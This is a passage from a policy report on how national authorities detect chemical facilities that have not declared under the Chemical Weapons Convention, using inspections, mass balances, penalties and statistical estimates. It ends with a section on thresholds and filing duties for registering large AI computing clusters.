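If the owner declines, officials need the power to enter. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* gives national inspectors that power. The Act is still in force, and its latest version on the Australian Government register is dated 14 October 2024. The details below come from the government's March 2016 text. The version in force from December 2018 until October 2024 kept the same headings for inspections, warrants and offences, but anyone copying these powers should check the current wording.

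The Act contains two powers of entry, and the more obvious one may not cover an undeclared plant. It lets inspectors enter a "declared facility", with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant, to check whether the operator is complying with the Act. Inside, they can search, take samples, copy documents and operate equipment. The magistrate needs to be satisfied only that the inspection is reasonably necessary, so inspectors don't have to suspect an offence.

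For OCPFs, the Act defines a declared facility as one "covered by a notification" that the Act requires. The operator of an undeclared plant has sent no notification, so its lawyer could argue that the power doesn't apply. But another clause allows inspections during the year in which the level of production "gives rise to the obligation to notify", whether or not the operator sent a notification. A magistrate might accept either reading.

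The other power avoids this dispute because it applies to any premises that inspectors have reasonable grounds to suspect contain evidence of an offence under the Act. Failing to notify an OCPF is an offence, so the production log of an undeclared plant would be evidence. If the occupier refuses entry, a magistrate can issue a warrant that names the offence, describes the evidence and lasts for up to seven days. Inspectors can then use reasonable force and seize what they find, but they must announce themselves first unless that would frustrate the search.

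The authority could probably get a warrant if a company has an environmental permit for 500 tonnes a year of organic synthesis but replies that it makes nothing. When the evidence is weak, such as an old directory entry that would not justify a warrant, the authority can start with a written notice. In Australia, this notice can go to anyone who seems able to give information relevant to a declaration. A supplier's delivery records, obtained this way, might then provide grounds for a warrant.

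Other countries have different rules on warrants. The Government of Uganda's *Toxic Chemicals Prohibition Control Act 2016* (2016) has a section on entry or search without a warrant, while the Government of Zambia's *Prohibition of the Development Production Stockpiling and use of Chemical Weapons* (2007) provides for a warrant for both national and OPCW inspections. Entry without a warrant is faster but removes an independent check on officials. Speed rarely matters much for an OCPF, because the plant can't undo last year's production while officials wait a day for a magistrate. The delay matters only if the company might destroy its records.

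### What officials look for at the plant

When OPCW inspectors visit a British site, the national authority normally sends two officials and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. A similar team could visit a suspected OCPF. It would need less time than the OPCW, which spent an average of about eight inspector-days per OCPF inspection in 2024, because its main task would be to find out how much the site synthesised last year.

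Officials can start with the equipment, because a company can't easily alter it for a visit. They note the number and size of the reactors and ask what each one is for. Size gives only an upper limit on output, because a reactor may stand idle for part of the year. Glass-lined or nickel-alloy reactors can handle corrosive chemistry, and a multi-purpose reactor can switch products from one month to the next. Officials should also ask to see buildings that the company describes as disused.

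Officials then compare the reactors with the records. UKNA's checklist for OCPFs includes production figures by month, week or batch, purchases and use of raw materials, product dispatches, maintenance and downtime, and the disposal of waste. Each of these can mislead on its own:

- The production log is the most direct record, but the company writes it. It may also leave out an intermediate that goes straight into another reactor.
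- Purchases of raw materials are harder to falsify, because the supplier has its own copy of the invoice. They overstate production if some of the material went into stock or was resold.
- Sales leave out anything the site uses itself, and they include goods that it bought from others.
- Waste records show how much raw material never became product. Small sites may only estimate this.
- Downtime records show on how many days a reactor could have run, which tests whether the number of batches in the log is plausible.

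A sample from a reactor can help identify the product if the company's description seems doubtful, but it can't show how many tonnes the plant made.

The team should also look at the documents that show who owns and operates the site, because a late declaration from the wrong legal entity would have to be redone, and a prosecution of the wrong company would fail.

### A mass balance for one site

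A mass balance compares the material that entered a site with the material that left it or stayed in stock. OPCW inspectors calculate one at sites with scheduled chemicals. At OCPFs, they instead check the declared total against the company's records. An undeclared site has no declared total to check, so a mass balance is worth the extra work there.

Harwick's Weir Street plant, the invented site that headed the candidate list, had a permit suggesting an output of 250 to 450 tonnes. Suppose it makes only ethyl acetate, a common solvent, by reacting acetic acid with ethanol. The manager shows officials a log of 123 batches of 1.5 tonnes each, about 185 tonnes in total. That is below the 200-tonne threshold, so the manager says the site does not have to declare.

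The officials test this by working out how much acetic acid reacted.

| Item | Acetic acid, tonnes | Possible error, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries during the year | 166 | ±2 |
| Less the increase in stock, from 14 to 20 tonnes | −6 | ±2 |
| Less unreacted acid in the waste | −8 | ±4 |
| Acid that reacted | 152 | ±8 |

Each molecule of acetic acid makes one molecule of ethyl acetate. Their molecular weights are about 60 and 88, so a tonne of acid makes about 1.47 tonnes of solvent, and the 152 tonnes of acid made about 223 tonnes. If every error were in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 211 tonnes or as high as 235, but both are above the threshold.

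The sales records support this. The site sold 196 tonnes of ethyl acetate and its stock rose by 9, for a total of 205 tonnes, or between 201 and 209 with an error of 4 tonnes either way. This total is lower than the estimate from the acid because it leaves out solvent the plant lost in distillation and cleaning. Before relying on it, officials would have to check that Harwick hadn't bought some of the solvent it sold.

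According to the downtime records, the reactor was available on about 150 working days. At one batch a day it could have made 225 tonnes, so the log may be missing up to 27 batches. Officials should ask about them before assuming dishonesty, since a second shift might have kept its own log.

The result depends heavily on the waste figure. If Harwick had kept no waste records, officials might have had to allow for anything between zero and 30 tonnes of lost acid. The estimate would then run from about 185 to 241 tonnes, a range that includes the 200-tonne threshold. Officials would need the sales records to decide the case, and the low end of the estimate from those records is only a tonne above the threshold. For a site this close to the threshold, the simplest solution may be to ask the company to declare voluntarily and keep better records next year.

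A mass balance works less well against a company that is hiding production, because the company could leave a supplier out of its accounts. Its recorded purchases and sales would then both be too low but would still match. Officials can guard against this by asking suppliers and customers for their own figures, or by comparing output with something the company has less reason to disguise, such as its steam or electricity use.

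### What OPCW inspections reveal about filing quality

Inspections of declared sites show how often companies make mistakes when they do file. After 108 of its 200 industry inspections in 2024 (54 percent), the OPCW recommended adding information to declarations. Eleven inspections led to an "issue requiring further attention", but inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the most serious finding. At three OCPFs, inspectors found on arrival that a declaration error had made the site appear subject to inspection when it wasn't.

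The first figure mostly reflects routine corrections. UKNA explains that requests for further information typically concern the site's name or address, number of plants, product codes or output range. Such corrections are common at OCPFs and on first inspections, and the company usually makes them in its next declaration. An issue requiring further attention is more serious, because it can mean that the company failed to declare work at one of the site's plants. The company and the national authority then have to correct and resubmit the declaration. Inspectors may record an uncertainty when missing records or restricted access prevent them from completing a mass balance or confirming that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemicals.

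So these inspections find undeclared activity, but only at sites that have declared something else. The OPCW doesn't report how many of the 11 issues involved undeclared activity.

Inspections of declared sites can't show how many sites are missing from the declarations. Suppose two countries each declare 100 OCPFs, but one has declared every site it should have and the other has left out 100. Inspectors could find the same small errors in both countries, because an undeclared site can't be selected for inspection. It also isn't safe to assume that countries with more filing errors have more undeclared sites. A country whose authority has just found many new declarants may have more errors in its filings than a country that has stopped looking.

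The 54 percent isn't a reliable estimate for all declared sites either. In 2024 the OPCW inspected 18 percent of the Schedule 2 sites open to inspection but only 3 percent of the OCPFs, and it didn't break down the 108 cases by type of site. The OPCW also reports that states updated the entries for 99.5 percent of declarable OCPFs that year, which is good evidence that they maintain their lists but no evidence that the lists are complete.

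### Challenge inspections and the requests that can precede them

A challenge inspection can last up to 84 hours, with a larger team than usual working around the clock. Under the Australian Government Act, the minister declares the premises a challenge inspection site, and inspectors enter by consent or with a warrant. They can search the site, take samples, question staff and monitor vehicles leaving the site. The state that asked for the inspection may send an observer, but the occupier can exclude the observer.

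No state has ever used this power, according to UKNA's undated guide, and the OPCW received no request in 2024. Britain and other states have held practice inspections with the OPCW, whose staff also train for such inspections. The power may still discourage a government from hiding a weapons plant, because a rival could ask for an inspection at any time.

States can ask questions before going that far. A briefing paper from the Hong Kong Legislative Council notes that a state may have to clarify activities that cause another state doubt, whether or not it has declared them. Under Australian law, if the occupier agrees, national inspectors can examine the site as they would in a challenge inspection, without the OPCW, and send the results to the country that asked. They can also bring inspectors from that country. This would suit a case where a trading partner has noticed unexplained exports,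 because it can settle the matter without a formal accusation. But if the occupier refuses, the national authority would need a search warrant.

### From a visit to a corrected declaration

If a visit shows that a site is above the threshold, the company files a late declaration and the authority checks it against its own estimate. The authority then adds the site to the country's declaration. For a Schedule 2 or 3 site, it may also have to correct the national totals. It also puts the company on its mailing list so that it can send next year's form without having to search for the company again.

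The authority has to decide how many missed years to ask about. OPCW inspectors normally check three previous years at a Schedule 2 site but only one at an OCPF, which suggests a reasonable minimum for each. Reconstructing ten years of output would take an acetone maker a lot of work, and the OPCW would learn little from it about what the plant can do now. The authority may still want to ask roughly what the plant made in earlier years, to find out how long its methods had missed the site.

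A government need not be very embarrassed about filing late. The OPCW counted 21 states with declarable activities that filed their entire declarations for 2024 after the deadline. A government that adds one overlooked plant is in a better position than any of them, as long as it explains the change.

The company should know that filing can open it to international inspection. In Australia, an OCPF can be inspected from the day its operator notifies the government until 90 days into the following year. An advisory visit at this point can prevent a second set of errors. Officials can also use the visit to explain that inspectors must protect trade secrets and that the company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. UKNA advises companies to do this sparingly, because covering equipment routinely arouses suspicion.

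### Penalties on paper

A company that fails to file usually commits an offence. Tanzman and Kellman compared the maximum penalties in 2000.

| Country | Maximum penalty for failing to report, in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Australia | 1 year in prison |
| Canada | 5 years in prison or a fine of 500,000 dollars |
| Germany | Administrative fine of 100,000 marks |
| New Zealand | 1 year in prison or a fine of 100,000 dollars |
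| South Korea | 2 years in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| Switzerland | Prison or a fine of 1 million francs |

The laws also differed on honest mistakes. Germany could fine a company for negligence. Switzerland reduced its maximum penalty for negligence to six months in prison or 100,000 francs. Australia, Britain and New Zealand did not punish a company that had a reasonable excuse. British law could also hold a director personally liable if the director's neglect had caused the offence.

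Tanzman and Kellman argue that without penalties, reporting depends on goodwill, and that penalties work only if the government funds enforcement. They give no examples of prosecutions, so their comparison doesn't show how courts have treated companies that failed to declare. A maximum of five years is a poor guide to the penalty a soap maker would receive for forgetting to declare.

Australia's Act sets heavier penalties for riskier chemicals. Making a Schedule 1 chemical without the required permit can bring five years in prison, a Schedule 2 chemical two years, and a Schedule 3 chemical a fine. Deliberately making a false statement to officials can bring two years in prison, twice the maximum for failing to notify an OCPF. The heavier penalty for lying is sensible, because a company that lies to an inspector does more harm to the system than one that didn't know it had to notify.

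The Act also makes it easy to prove that a company didn't notify. The Director keeps a register of permits and notifications, and a certified copy that lacks the company's name is initial proof. If the company claims a reasonable excuse, it has to point to evidence of one. Prosecutors still have to prove that the site passed the threshold, so a mass balance like Harwick's could decide the case. An estimate of 211 to 235 tonnes would be useful evidence, but one of 185 to 241 would leave a court in doubt because part of that range is below the threshold.

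Some sanctions don't need a court. If a company applies late for an Australian permit, the Director can name it in an annual report to Parliament. The late application is still valid, and the minister can backdate the permit to an earlier day in the year it covers. This appears to let the government bring a company into compliance even if it comes forward a few months late. These provisions cover only permits, so they don't apply to operators of OCPFs.

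### Whether to go easy on companies that come forward

Heavy fines may discourage disclosure. A manager who discovers that the company should have filed for the past five years may decide that silence is safer than confessing. But a company that expects leniency may have little reason to file on time. How much each effect matters depends on what the company knows and how likely it is to be caught.

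A company that has never heard of the Convention can't be deterred by a fine or plan to exploit an amnesty. The response to the American chemical security letters of 2013 is consistent with many non-filers not knowing they had a duty to file. Leniency is useful when such companies find out and have to choose between filing late and staying quiet.

The choice is different for a company that already knows it should file. Suppose filing costs £2,000 a year, the company has skipped the last five years, and the fine would be £100,000. If it sees a 30 percent chance of discovery in the next five years, staying silent costs it £30,000 on average. If the authority charges the full fine even to companies that come forward, confessing costs £100,000 plus £10,000 for the next five years of filing, so the company stays silent. Raising the fine for everyone doesn't change this, because it adds more to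 the cost of confessing than to the expected cost of silence.

A smaller late fee for companies that come forward, such as £15,000, would encourage disclosure without rewarding delay. Any fee below £20,000 makes coming forward cheaper than staying silent, and one above £10,000 also takes back what the company saved by not filing.

Leniency works only if the company thinks it may be caught. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, staying silent costs the company £10,000 on average, the same as five years of filing, so it gains nothing by coming forward even if the authority waives the charge completely. An authority that offers leniency therefore still has to search for non-declarers.

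The calculation leaves out managers who would file simply because the law requires it, and those who fear prison or bad publicity more than a fine. It still suggests some terms for a leniency scheme. Only companies that come forward before receiving a letter about their own site should qualify, since otherwise they could wait for the letter at no risk. The charge should rise with each year that the company knew of its duty, and the authority should publish the terms so that managers can work out the cost without calling first. A company that gave a false answer to a legal notice should get no discount.

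An authority starting its first search could waive the charge for a limited period, such as six months, because it will have done little until then to tell companies about the rule. It should hesitate to repeat the offer, since a second amnesty would lead companies to wait for a third.

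## Estimating how many companies are still missing

After a national authority searches records, writes to companies and visits plants, its list of declared sites will be longer, but the length of the list doesn't show how many sites are still missing. The number of declared sites depends on both how many sites pass the threshold and what share of them the authority has found. Other figures help to separate these two factors in India, where the number of declared sites has risen, and in Britain, where it has fallen.

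### Why India's count rose

The number of OCPFs India declared jumped over three years, from 360 for 2007 to 445 for 2008, 509 for 2009 and 532 for 2010, according to National Authority CWC. It then stayed between 518 and 537 until 2016, before climbing slowly to 602 in 2023.

Indian officials credit outreach for the early growth. The Indian parliament's Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers asked whether anyone had evaluated the government's awareness programmes. Officials replied that the number of declarable units of all kinds had risen from 160 in 2003 to 589 in 2009. They had held 13 programmes in 2008–09 alone.

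Industrial growth probably explains only a small part of that rise. From 2003–04 to 2005–06, output of major chemicals grew by at most 6.8 percent a year, according to the Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers. If the number of declarable units had grown at that rate from 160 in 2003, it would have been about 237 in 2009, roughly 350 fewer than officials reported. Most of the additional 350 were presumably existing plants that had not declared before. If so, more than half of India's declarable sites were missing from the 2003 total, and nobody could have detected this from the total alone.

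Outreach may explain only part of the change. India's Convention statute took effect only in July 2005, so companies became legally required to declare partway through the period. Some had also held back on purpose. An industry official in Gujarat said in Business Standard's *Chemical Weapon Convention sees positive response* (2007) that companies there had been sceptical of declaring because they feared leaks of confidential information.

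The figures for 2008–09 are better evidence of improved detection. Output of major chemicals fell by 5.2 percent that year, yet the number of declared OCPFs rose by 64, or 14 percent, between 2008 and 2009. Output in tonnes depends mostly on the largest plants, so small ones could have opened during the slump, but it would be surprising if 64 had.

Even the starting figure is uncertain. A text from the Indian Chemical Council gives 449 OCPFs for 2007 instead of 360. That is close to the authority's figure for 2008, so one source may date its figures by year of filing and the other by year of production. Starting from 449, the rise to 2010 would be 18 percent instead of 48 percent.

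Since 2010 the count has grown by about 1 percent a year, which new factories could easily explain. The Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Annual Report 2025-26* puts recent growth in the sector's value added at 4.4 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation. Outreach has continued, and the Indian Chemical Council's *84th Annual Report 2025* lists 21 awareness programmes. The slowdown could mean few undeclared plants were left to find. It could also mean that the programmes mostly reached companies that already declared, as the Maharashtra programmes did in 2019, or that the authority lacked the staff to search. The authority had a very small office in New Delhi and no presence in the rest of the country, according to the Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers' *The Chemical Weapons Convention (Amendment) Bill, 2010* (2010).

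### Why Britain's count fell

Every year, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero publishes the number of British organisations in each category, but its latest report gives no reason for the changes. Each row below covers activity in the year before.

| Year of filing | Unlisted organic chemicals | Schedule 3 | Small quantities or trade only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 153 | 14 | Not collected |
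| 2006 | 134 | 10 | 285 |
| 2009 | 111 | 7 | 199 |
| 2013 | 93 | 5 | 291 |
| 2025 | 66 | 0 | 253 |

Plant closures plausibly explain much of the fall. The number of organisations declaring Schedule 3 chemicals went from 14 to none. An authority can trace those chemicals by name through suppliers and customs records, so it is unlikely to have lost track of all 14 organisations. If production of listed chemicals really fell this much, production of unlisted ones probably fell too.

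The last column, the number of organisations reporting small quantities or trade, is harder to explain by closures. It fell by 30 percent between 2006 and 2009, then rose by 46 percent in four years. Traders and laboratories probably didn't disappear and return that quickly, so the authority may have changed whom it asked or how it counted. The number declaring unlisted organic chemicals fell by 17 percent between 2006 and 2009 and never recovered. If an administrative change caused part of that fall, some producers may have stopped declaring while still required to.

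The authority could settle this by finding out what happened to each organisation that left. It may have closed, merged with another declarer, fallen below the threshold or switched to exempt products. If no explanation is found, the organisation goes back on the candidate list. India makes this easier for Schedule 2 and 3 sites, because a site the government has recognised as declarable must keep filing even in years when it falls below the threshold, so a missing filing is always a reason to ask. The rules that the Indian Chemical Council sets out contain no similar duty for OCPFs.

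When the number of declared sites rises, officials can separate growth from better detection by asking each new declarer when it first passed the threshold. Suppose 40 sites declare for the first time. If 12 passed the threshold last year and 28 passed it earlier, growth accounts for 12 and better detection for 28. The dates also show how long the 28 late declarers went unnoticed.

### Estimating the total from two lists

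These checks explain changes in the count but don't show how many companies are still missing. One way to estimate that number is to measure how much two separately compiled lists overlap. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release a first catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A contains the 240 companies that have declared. List B contains 150 companies that officials found through environmental permits and confirmed to be above the threshold, and 120 companies are on both lists. The estimated total is the size of A times the size of B, divided by the overlap:

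240 × 150 ÷ 120 = 300

List A contains 120 of the 150 companies on list B, or 80 percent. If it also contains 80 percent of all declarable companies, then its 240 companies imply a total of about 300. The two lists together contain 270 different companies (240 + 150 − 120), so about 30 are on neither. Another 30 are only on list B, so the authority knows their names. In total, about 60 companies have failed to declare.

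Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a 95 percent range of about 283 to 317 companies, so between 13 and 47 could be on neither list. That range is valid only if several assumptions hold.

Both lists must cover the same year and contain only companies that owe a declaration. If 15 of the 30 companies found only on list B are exempt, list B shrinks to 135, the estimated total falls to 270, and the estimated number on neither list falls from 30 to 15. An authority that used a permit list without checking each company's output would therefore overestimate how many companies were missing.

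Officials also have to match companies correctly between the two lists. If 10 of the 120 companies on both lists have changed their names and nobody notices, the overlap appears to be 110. The estimated total then rises to 327, and the estimated number on neither list rises to 47. A false match lowers both estimates and makes the declarations look more complete than they are.

The estimate assumes that being on one list makes a company no more or less likely to be on the other, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. A large company with a compliance department probably both declares and holds the right permits, while a small one may do neither. This makes the overlap between the lists too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, if another 100 companies never appeared in any official record, the two lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 300, but the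 true total would be 400.

Dividing the companies by size can correct part of the error. Suppose the same lists break down as follows.

| Companies | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimated total | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200 | 120 | 110 | 218 | 8 |
| Small | 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 60 |
| Sum of the two groups | 240 | 150 | 120 | 338 | 68 |

The estimated number of companies on neither list has more than doubled, and nearly all of them are small. The figure of 60 is very uncertain because only 10 small companies are on both lists, but the authority can still use it to decide where to search next.

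The choice of list B matters more than the arithmetic. An industry association's membership list would be a poor one to use, because its members hear about the Convention from the association. Environmental permits are better, and records that have nothing to do with chemical regulation may be better still. Officials should compare the lists before they write to the companies on list B, because some of those companies will declare after getting a letter and join list A.

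In public data for Alabama, 37 ammonium nitrate sites were on both the state and the federal list, and 54 were on only one. To roughly estimate how many were on neither, multiply the number on only the state list by the number on only the federal list, then divide by the 37 on both. The estimate is highest, at about 20 (27 × 27 ÷ 37), if the 54 sites split evenly between the lists. Because the two lists followed different rules, those 20 sites did not necessarily break the federal rules.

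### Random checks of companies thought exempt

An authority can draw its random sample from all the companies it has set aside as exempt, as well as those that replied "no", and examine the production records of the companies it picks.

Suppose the authority has set aside 2,000 companies as exempt, checks 60 of them at random and finds that none has to declare. Some of the other 1,940 may still have to. If 5 percent of the 2,000 did, each check would have a 95 percent chance of finding an exempt company, and the chance of 60 such results in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 percent. Because that is so unlikely, the authority can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 100 of the 2,000 companies, or 5 percent, have to declare.

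A quick way to get this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of checks.

| Companies checked, none declarable | Upper limit, share | Upper limit, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 60 | 5% | 100 |
| 150 | 2% | 40 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |

The true number may be zero, but an upper limit of 100 is not very reassuring if the country has only 300 declared sites. If one of the 60 companies does have to declare, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent, or 150 companies.

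The checks have to be more thorough than the method that set the companies aside, or they will repeat its mistakes. If the checks catch only 80 percent of the companies that owe a declaration, the upper limit after 60 clean checks is about 6 percent rather than 5 percent. Companies that refuse a check can't simply be replaced with more cooperative ones, because those with something to hide are more likely to refuse. Officials should report refusals separately or count them as possible failures.

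An authority may prefer to check the companies it finds most suspicious. That will probably uncover more non-declarers for the same effort, but the results can't be applied to the other companies. A compromise is to check a random sample from one risky group. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 companies have permits that mention synthesis. If the authority checks 60 of those 200 at random and finds no non-declarers, the upper limit for that group is about 10 non-declarers. The checks give no information about the other 1,800 companies.

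Random checks of this kind also miss any company that the authority has never heard of. To find those companies, officials could choose industrial estates at random and visit every factory on them. If they visited 20 of 400 estates and found three undeclared plants, the estimate for all 400 would be 60. With so few cases, the 95 percent range would be wide, from about 12 to 175. The method would also still miss plants outside industrial estates.

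A broad register would make sampling easier. In 2010 India had not yet brought its compulsory registration rule into force, partly because the rule set no minimum quantity and would have covered many units below the declaration thresholds. The Standing Committee on Chemicals and Fertilizers reported that the Indian Chemical Council had proposed separating registration from declaration, so that companies would register first and only those above the thresholds would declare. The government wanted to limit registration to companies above the thresholds. That would spare small firms some paperwork, but it would also leave the authority without a list of companies just below the thresholds, where random checks are most useful.

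### Why punctual filing is a poor guide

The OPCW regularly reports how many states file on time, which is much easier to measure than whether their declarations are complete. The table covers only states that had something to declare. The 2021 figures come from the OPCW (2023), the 2023 figures from the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), and the 2024 figures from the OPCW's April 2026 note.

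| Year of activity | States that filed | On time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 82 | 67 | 82% |
| 2023 | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| 2024 | 90 | 69 | 77% |

The first two rows include filings up to the end of the following year, and the last row includes three more months. Of the 72 states that filed on time for 2025, six had nothing to declare. Punctuality has improved since 2003, but not steadily. The number of states that missed the deadline fell from 48 for 2003 to 8 for 2018, rose to 28 for 2019, and was 20 for 2023.

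The OPCW counts a state's whole declaration as on time if at least one part arrives before the deadline. A state could therefore file its trade totals in March and its list of OCPFs in July without being counted as late.

A state can also file too early to give complete figures. The OPCW dates Uzbekistan's declaration of its activities in 2024 to 5 December 2024. If that date is right, the declaration could not have included actual figures for the last weeks of the year, and a plant that passed 200 tonnes in mid-December might be missing from it. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, a year late. The delay hurt the OPCW's planning, but the declaration may be as complete as one filed on time.

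A state that files a nil declaration, reporting that it has nothing to declare, may have searched thoroughly or not at all. The same is true of a state that files nothing. Eleven states filed nil declarations for 2024, although the Convention doesn't require them.

The Secretariat looks for states that stop filing. It contacted eight that had declared activities for 2022 but filed nothing for 2023, and asked whether those activities were still declarable. This can catch a state that has forgotten to file, but it depends on an earlier declaration, so it can't reveal a plant that has never been declared.

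### What an authority could publish

We found no independent estimate of how many OCPFs are undeclared, in any country or worldwide. National authorities are in the best position to produce one, and they could publish the necessary figures without naming companies.

| Figure for the year | Use to an outside reader |
|---|---|
| New declarers, divided by whether they first passed the threshold that year or earlier | Separates industrial growth from better detection |
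| Sites that stopped declaring, by reason, with a row for "unknown" | Shows whether closures explain a fall |
| Confirmed declarable companies on each of two lists and on both | Allows others to repeat the two-list estimate |
| Random checks completed, refused, and found declarable | Gives an upper limit for companies wrongly thought exempt |
| Candidates still unresolved at the end of the year | Shows how much of the search remains |

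In a country with only a few chemical companies, even these totals could identify one of them, so the authority might have to combine totals from several years. It should also describe how it compiled each list, because readers can't judge an overlap without knowing whether the lists are independent. Transfer discrepancies would add little here, since they cover only scheduled chemicals.

An authority that publishes a low estimate of how complete its list is may look worse than one that publishes nothing. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing to publish the same figures. The alternative is to judge authorities by the number of declarations they collect, as Indian officials invited parliament to do. That rewards them for finding non-declarers, but also for accepting declarations from sites that don't have to declare.

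## Deciding which AI clusters must register, and learning from comparable registers

The Convention defines who must file a declaration, so a national authority can estimate how many companies have failed to file. A regulator of AI clusters would first have to decide how large a cluster must be to require registration, what counts as one cluster and who has to file. Governments have already tried several answers, mostly in laws about electricity.

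### Duties on models and duties on facilities

Some AI laws attach duties to a model, regardless of which computers trained it, and don't require anyone to register a cluster. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53, a 2025 California law, puts safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

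These thresholds count the total operations in a training run, whereas cluster size is measured in operations per second. A cluster with a top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about 29. But a list of models would be a poor substitute for a list of clusters, because a developer may have rented the cluster from another company, and a cluster that only runs finished models would never trigger a duty based on training.

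In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to collect such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

To measure energy use, the EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every May, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) lists what they report, which includes the owner, operator, location, electricity use and server capacity, but not the number of AI chips.

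The EU is still changing these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), a draft from March, would drop the questions on data traffic and let smaller or unfinished data centers file voluntarily. In September the Commission proposed a scheme to rate data centers' energy and water use, and it plans to propose minimum standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

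American federal law was less advanced in April 2026. *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) described two bills then before Congress. The Clean Cloud Act would direct federal agencies to collect information from data centers, cryptocurrency mines and their electricity suppliers. The Data Center Transparency Act would require federal reports on data centers' use of electricity and water. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, had started three voluntary pilot studies of data centers and planned to follow them with a mandatory survey.

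Texas already requires large cryptocurrency mines to register. A mine is a building full of specialised chips that earn digital currency by solving computational puzzles. Like an AI cluster, it uses a lot of power and needs few staff.

### Thresholds in chips, power and speed

The thresholds in these rules use different units, so the table compares them using Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server, or 1.5 kilowatts when cooling is also included.

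| Rule | Threshold | Approximate equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| German energy efficiency law | 300 kilowatts of connected load | 200 |
| EU reporting rule | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | 400 |
| Texas mining register | More than 75 megawatts of total load, at least 10% of it interruptible | 50,000 |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data center with a fast internal network | 50,000 to 100,000 |

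The European thresholds cover many data centers that contain no AI cluster. A regulator interested only in the largest clusters would want thresholds closer to those in the last two rows.

Power is the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check. The electricity company knows how much power a site has contracted for, and the substation and cooling equipment allow a rough estimate. But power doesn't show what the computers do. It also becomes a worse measure of computing speed as chips improve. If a later chip performs four times as many operations per watt as the H100, a cluster that matches the speed of a 75-megawatt H100 cluster would need only about 19 megawatts, and a 75-megawatt threshold would miss it.

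A threshold based on the number of chips is simple for the operator, who can count them. Outsiders can't see the chips inside a building, although the seller knows how many it delivered. The law would also need a list of which chips count, updated as new ones appear.

Computing speed is closest to what an AI regulator cares about, but nobody can measure it from outside. Even the operator has to calculate it, and the result depends on the number format, which the executive order didn't specify. An operator with 60,000 H100s could have claimed to be below the threshold, at 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, while an official using 8-bit numbers would have calculated 1.2 × 10²⁰ and expected a report.

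The regulator should probably use power and speed together. Any site above, say, 10 megawatts would have to answer a short questionnaire about its chips, but only clusters above a defined speed would have to register. An operator that replied that its cluster was too small would at least have given the regulator a figure to check. The regulator would have to lower the power threshold from time to time as chips became more efficient.

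### Leased space, split sites and gradual growth

Suppose a building draws 90 megawatts and has two tenants, each with 30,000 H100s on its own network. If the law applies a 75-megawatt threshold to whole buildings, the site must be registered even though neither tenant's cluster draws that much power. If the threshold is instead 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second for each cluster, neither tenant has to register. But if the tenants are subsidiaries of one company and connect their chips, they have a single cluster of 60,000 H100s and should register it. The law therefore needs to count connected chips under common control as one cluster, even if the leases are in different names.

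Sites with mixed uses raise a similar problem. When Texas was writing its rule, Satoshi Energy asked for registration to apply only where cryptocurrency mining used at least half of a site's electricity. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* rejected this because the statute covered any facility that mined. An AI statute should specify whether mixed-use sites must register, or operators may argue that a building used mainly for web hosting doesn't count.

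An operator could also put 30,000 chips in each of two buildings a kilometre apart and link them by fibre. The executive order counted only machines in a single data center, so the operator could have argued that it had two small clusters. The Convention's definition of a plant site partly avoids this problem because it covers several plants in one locality under one operational control. AI clusters need a broader definition, since buildings in different towns can work on the same training run. The registration form could include a question about fast links to other sites.

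Clusters also grow much faster than chemical plants. If operators had to register each year by May of the following year, a cluster that passed the threshold in January would first appear in the register 16 months later. If its operator added 4,000 chips a month, it would have 64,000 more by then.

A duty to register planned capacity would give earlier notice, but it would also cover projects that nobody builds. The Congressional Research Service reports that in December 2025 the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests to connect about 226 gigawatts of large loads, mostly data centers. That is about half of average US power demand, so developers will surely not build all of it. Operators could register when they sign a contract for power, and again when the chips are running.

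### Who should file

The building's owner is easy to find and knows how much power each tenant uses, but may know little about the tenants' equipment. European data centers have already had this problem. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, said it was still unclear whether tenants could share their data with the building's operator, and asked for tenants to have until 2026 to share it.

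The owner of the chips may be no better placed to register the cluster, because a bank or leasing company can own thousands of chips without knowing how they are connected. A cloud customer knows what it is computing but may not know which building it is using, and it may rent the chips for only a few weeks. If customers had to file, the regulator would receive many reports about the same cluster and none about idle capacity.

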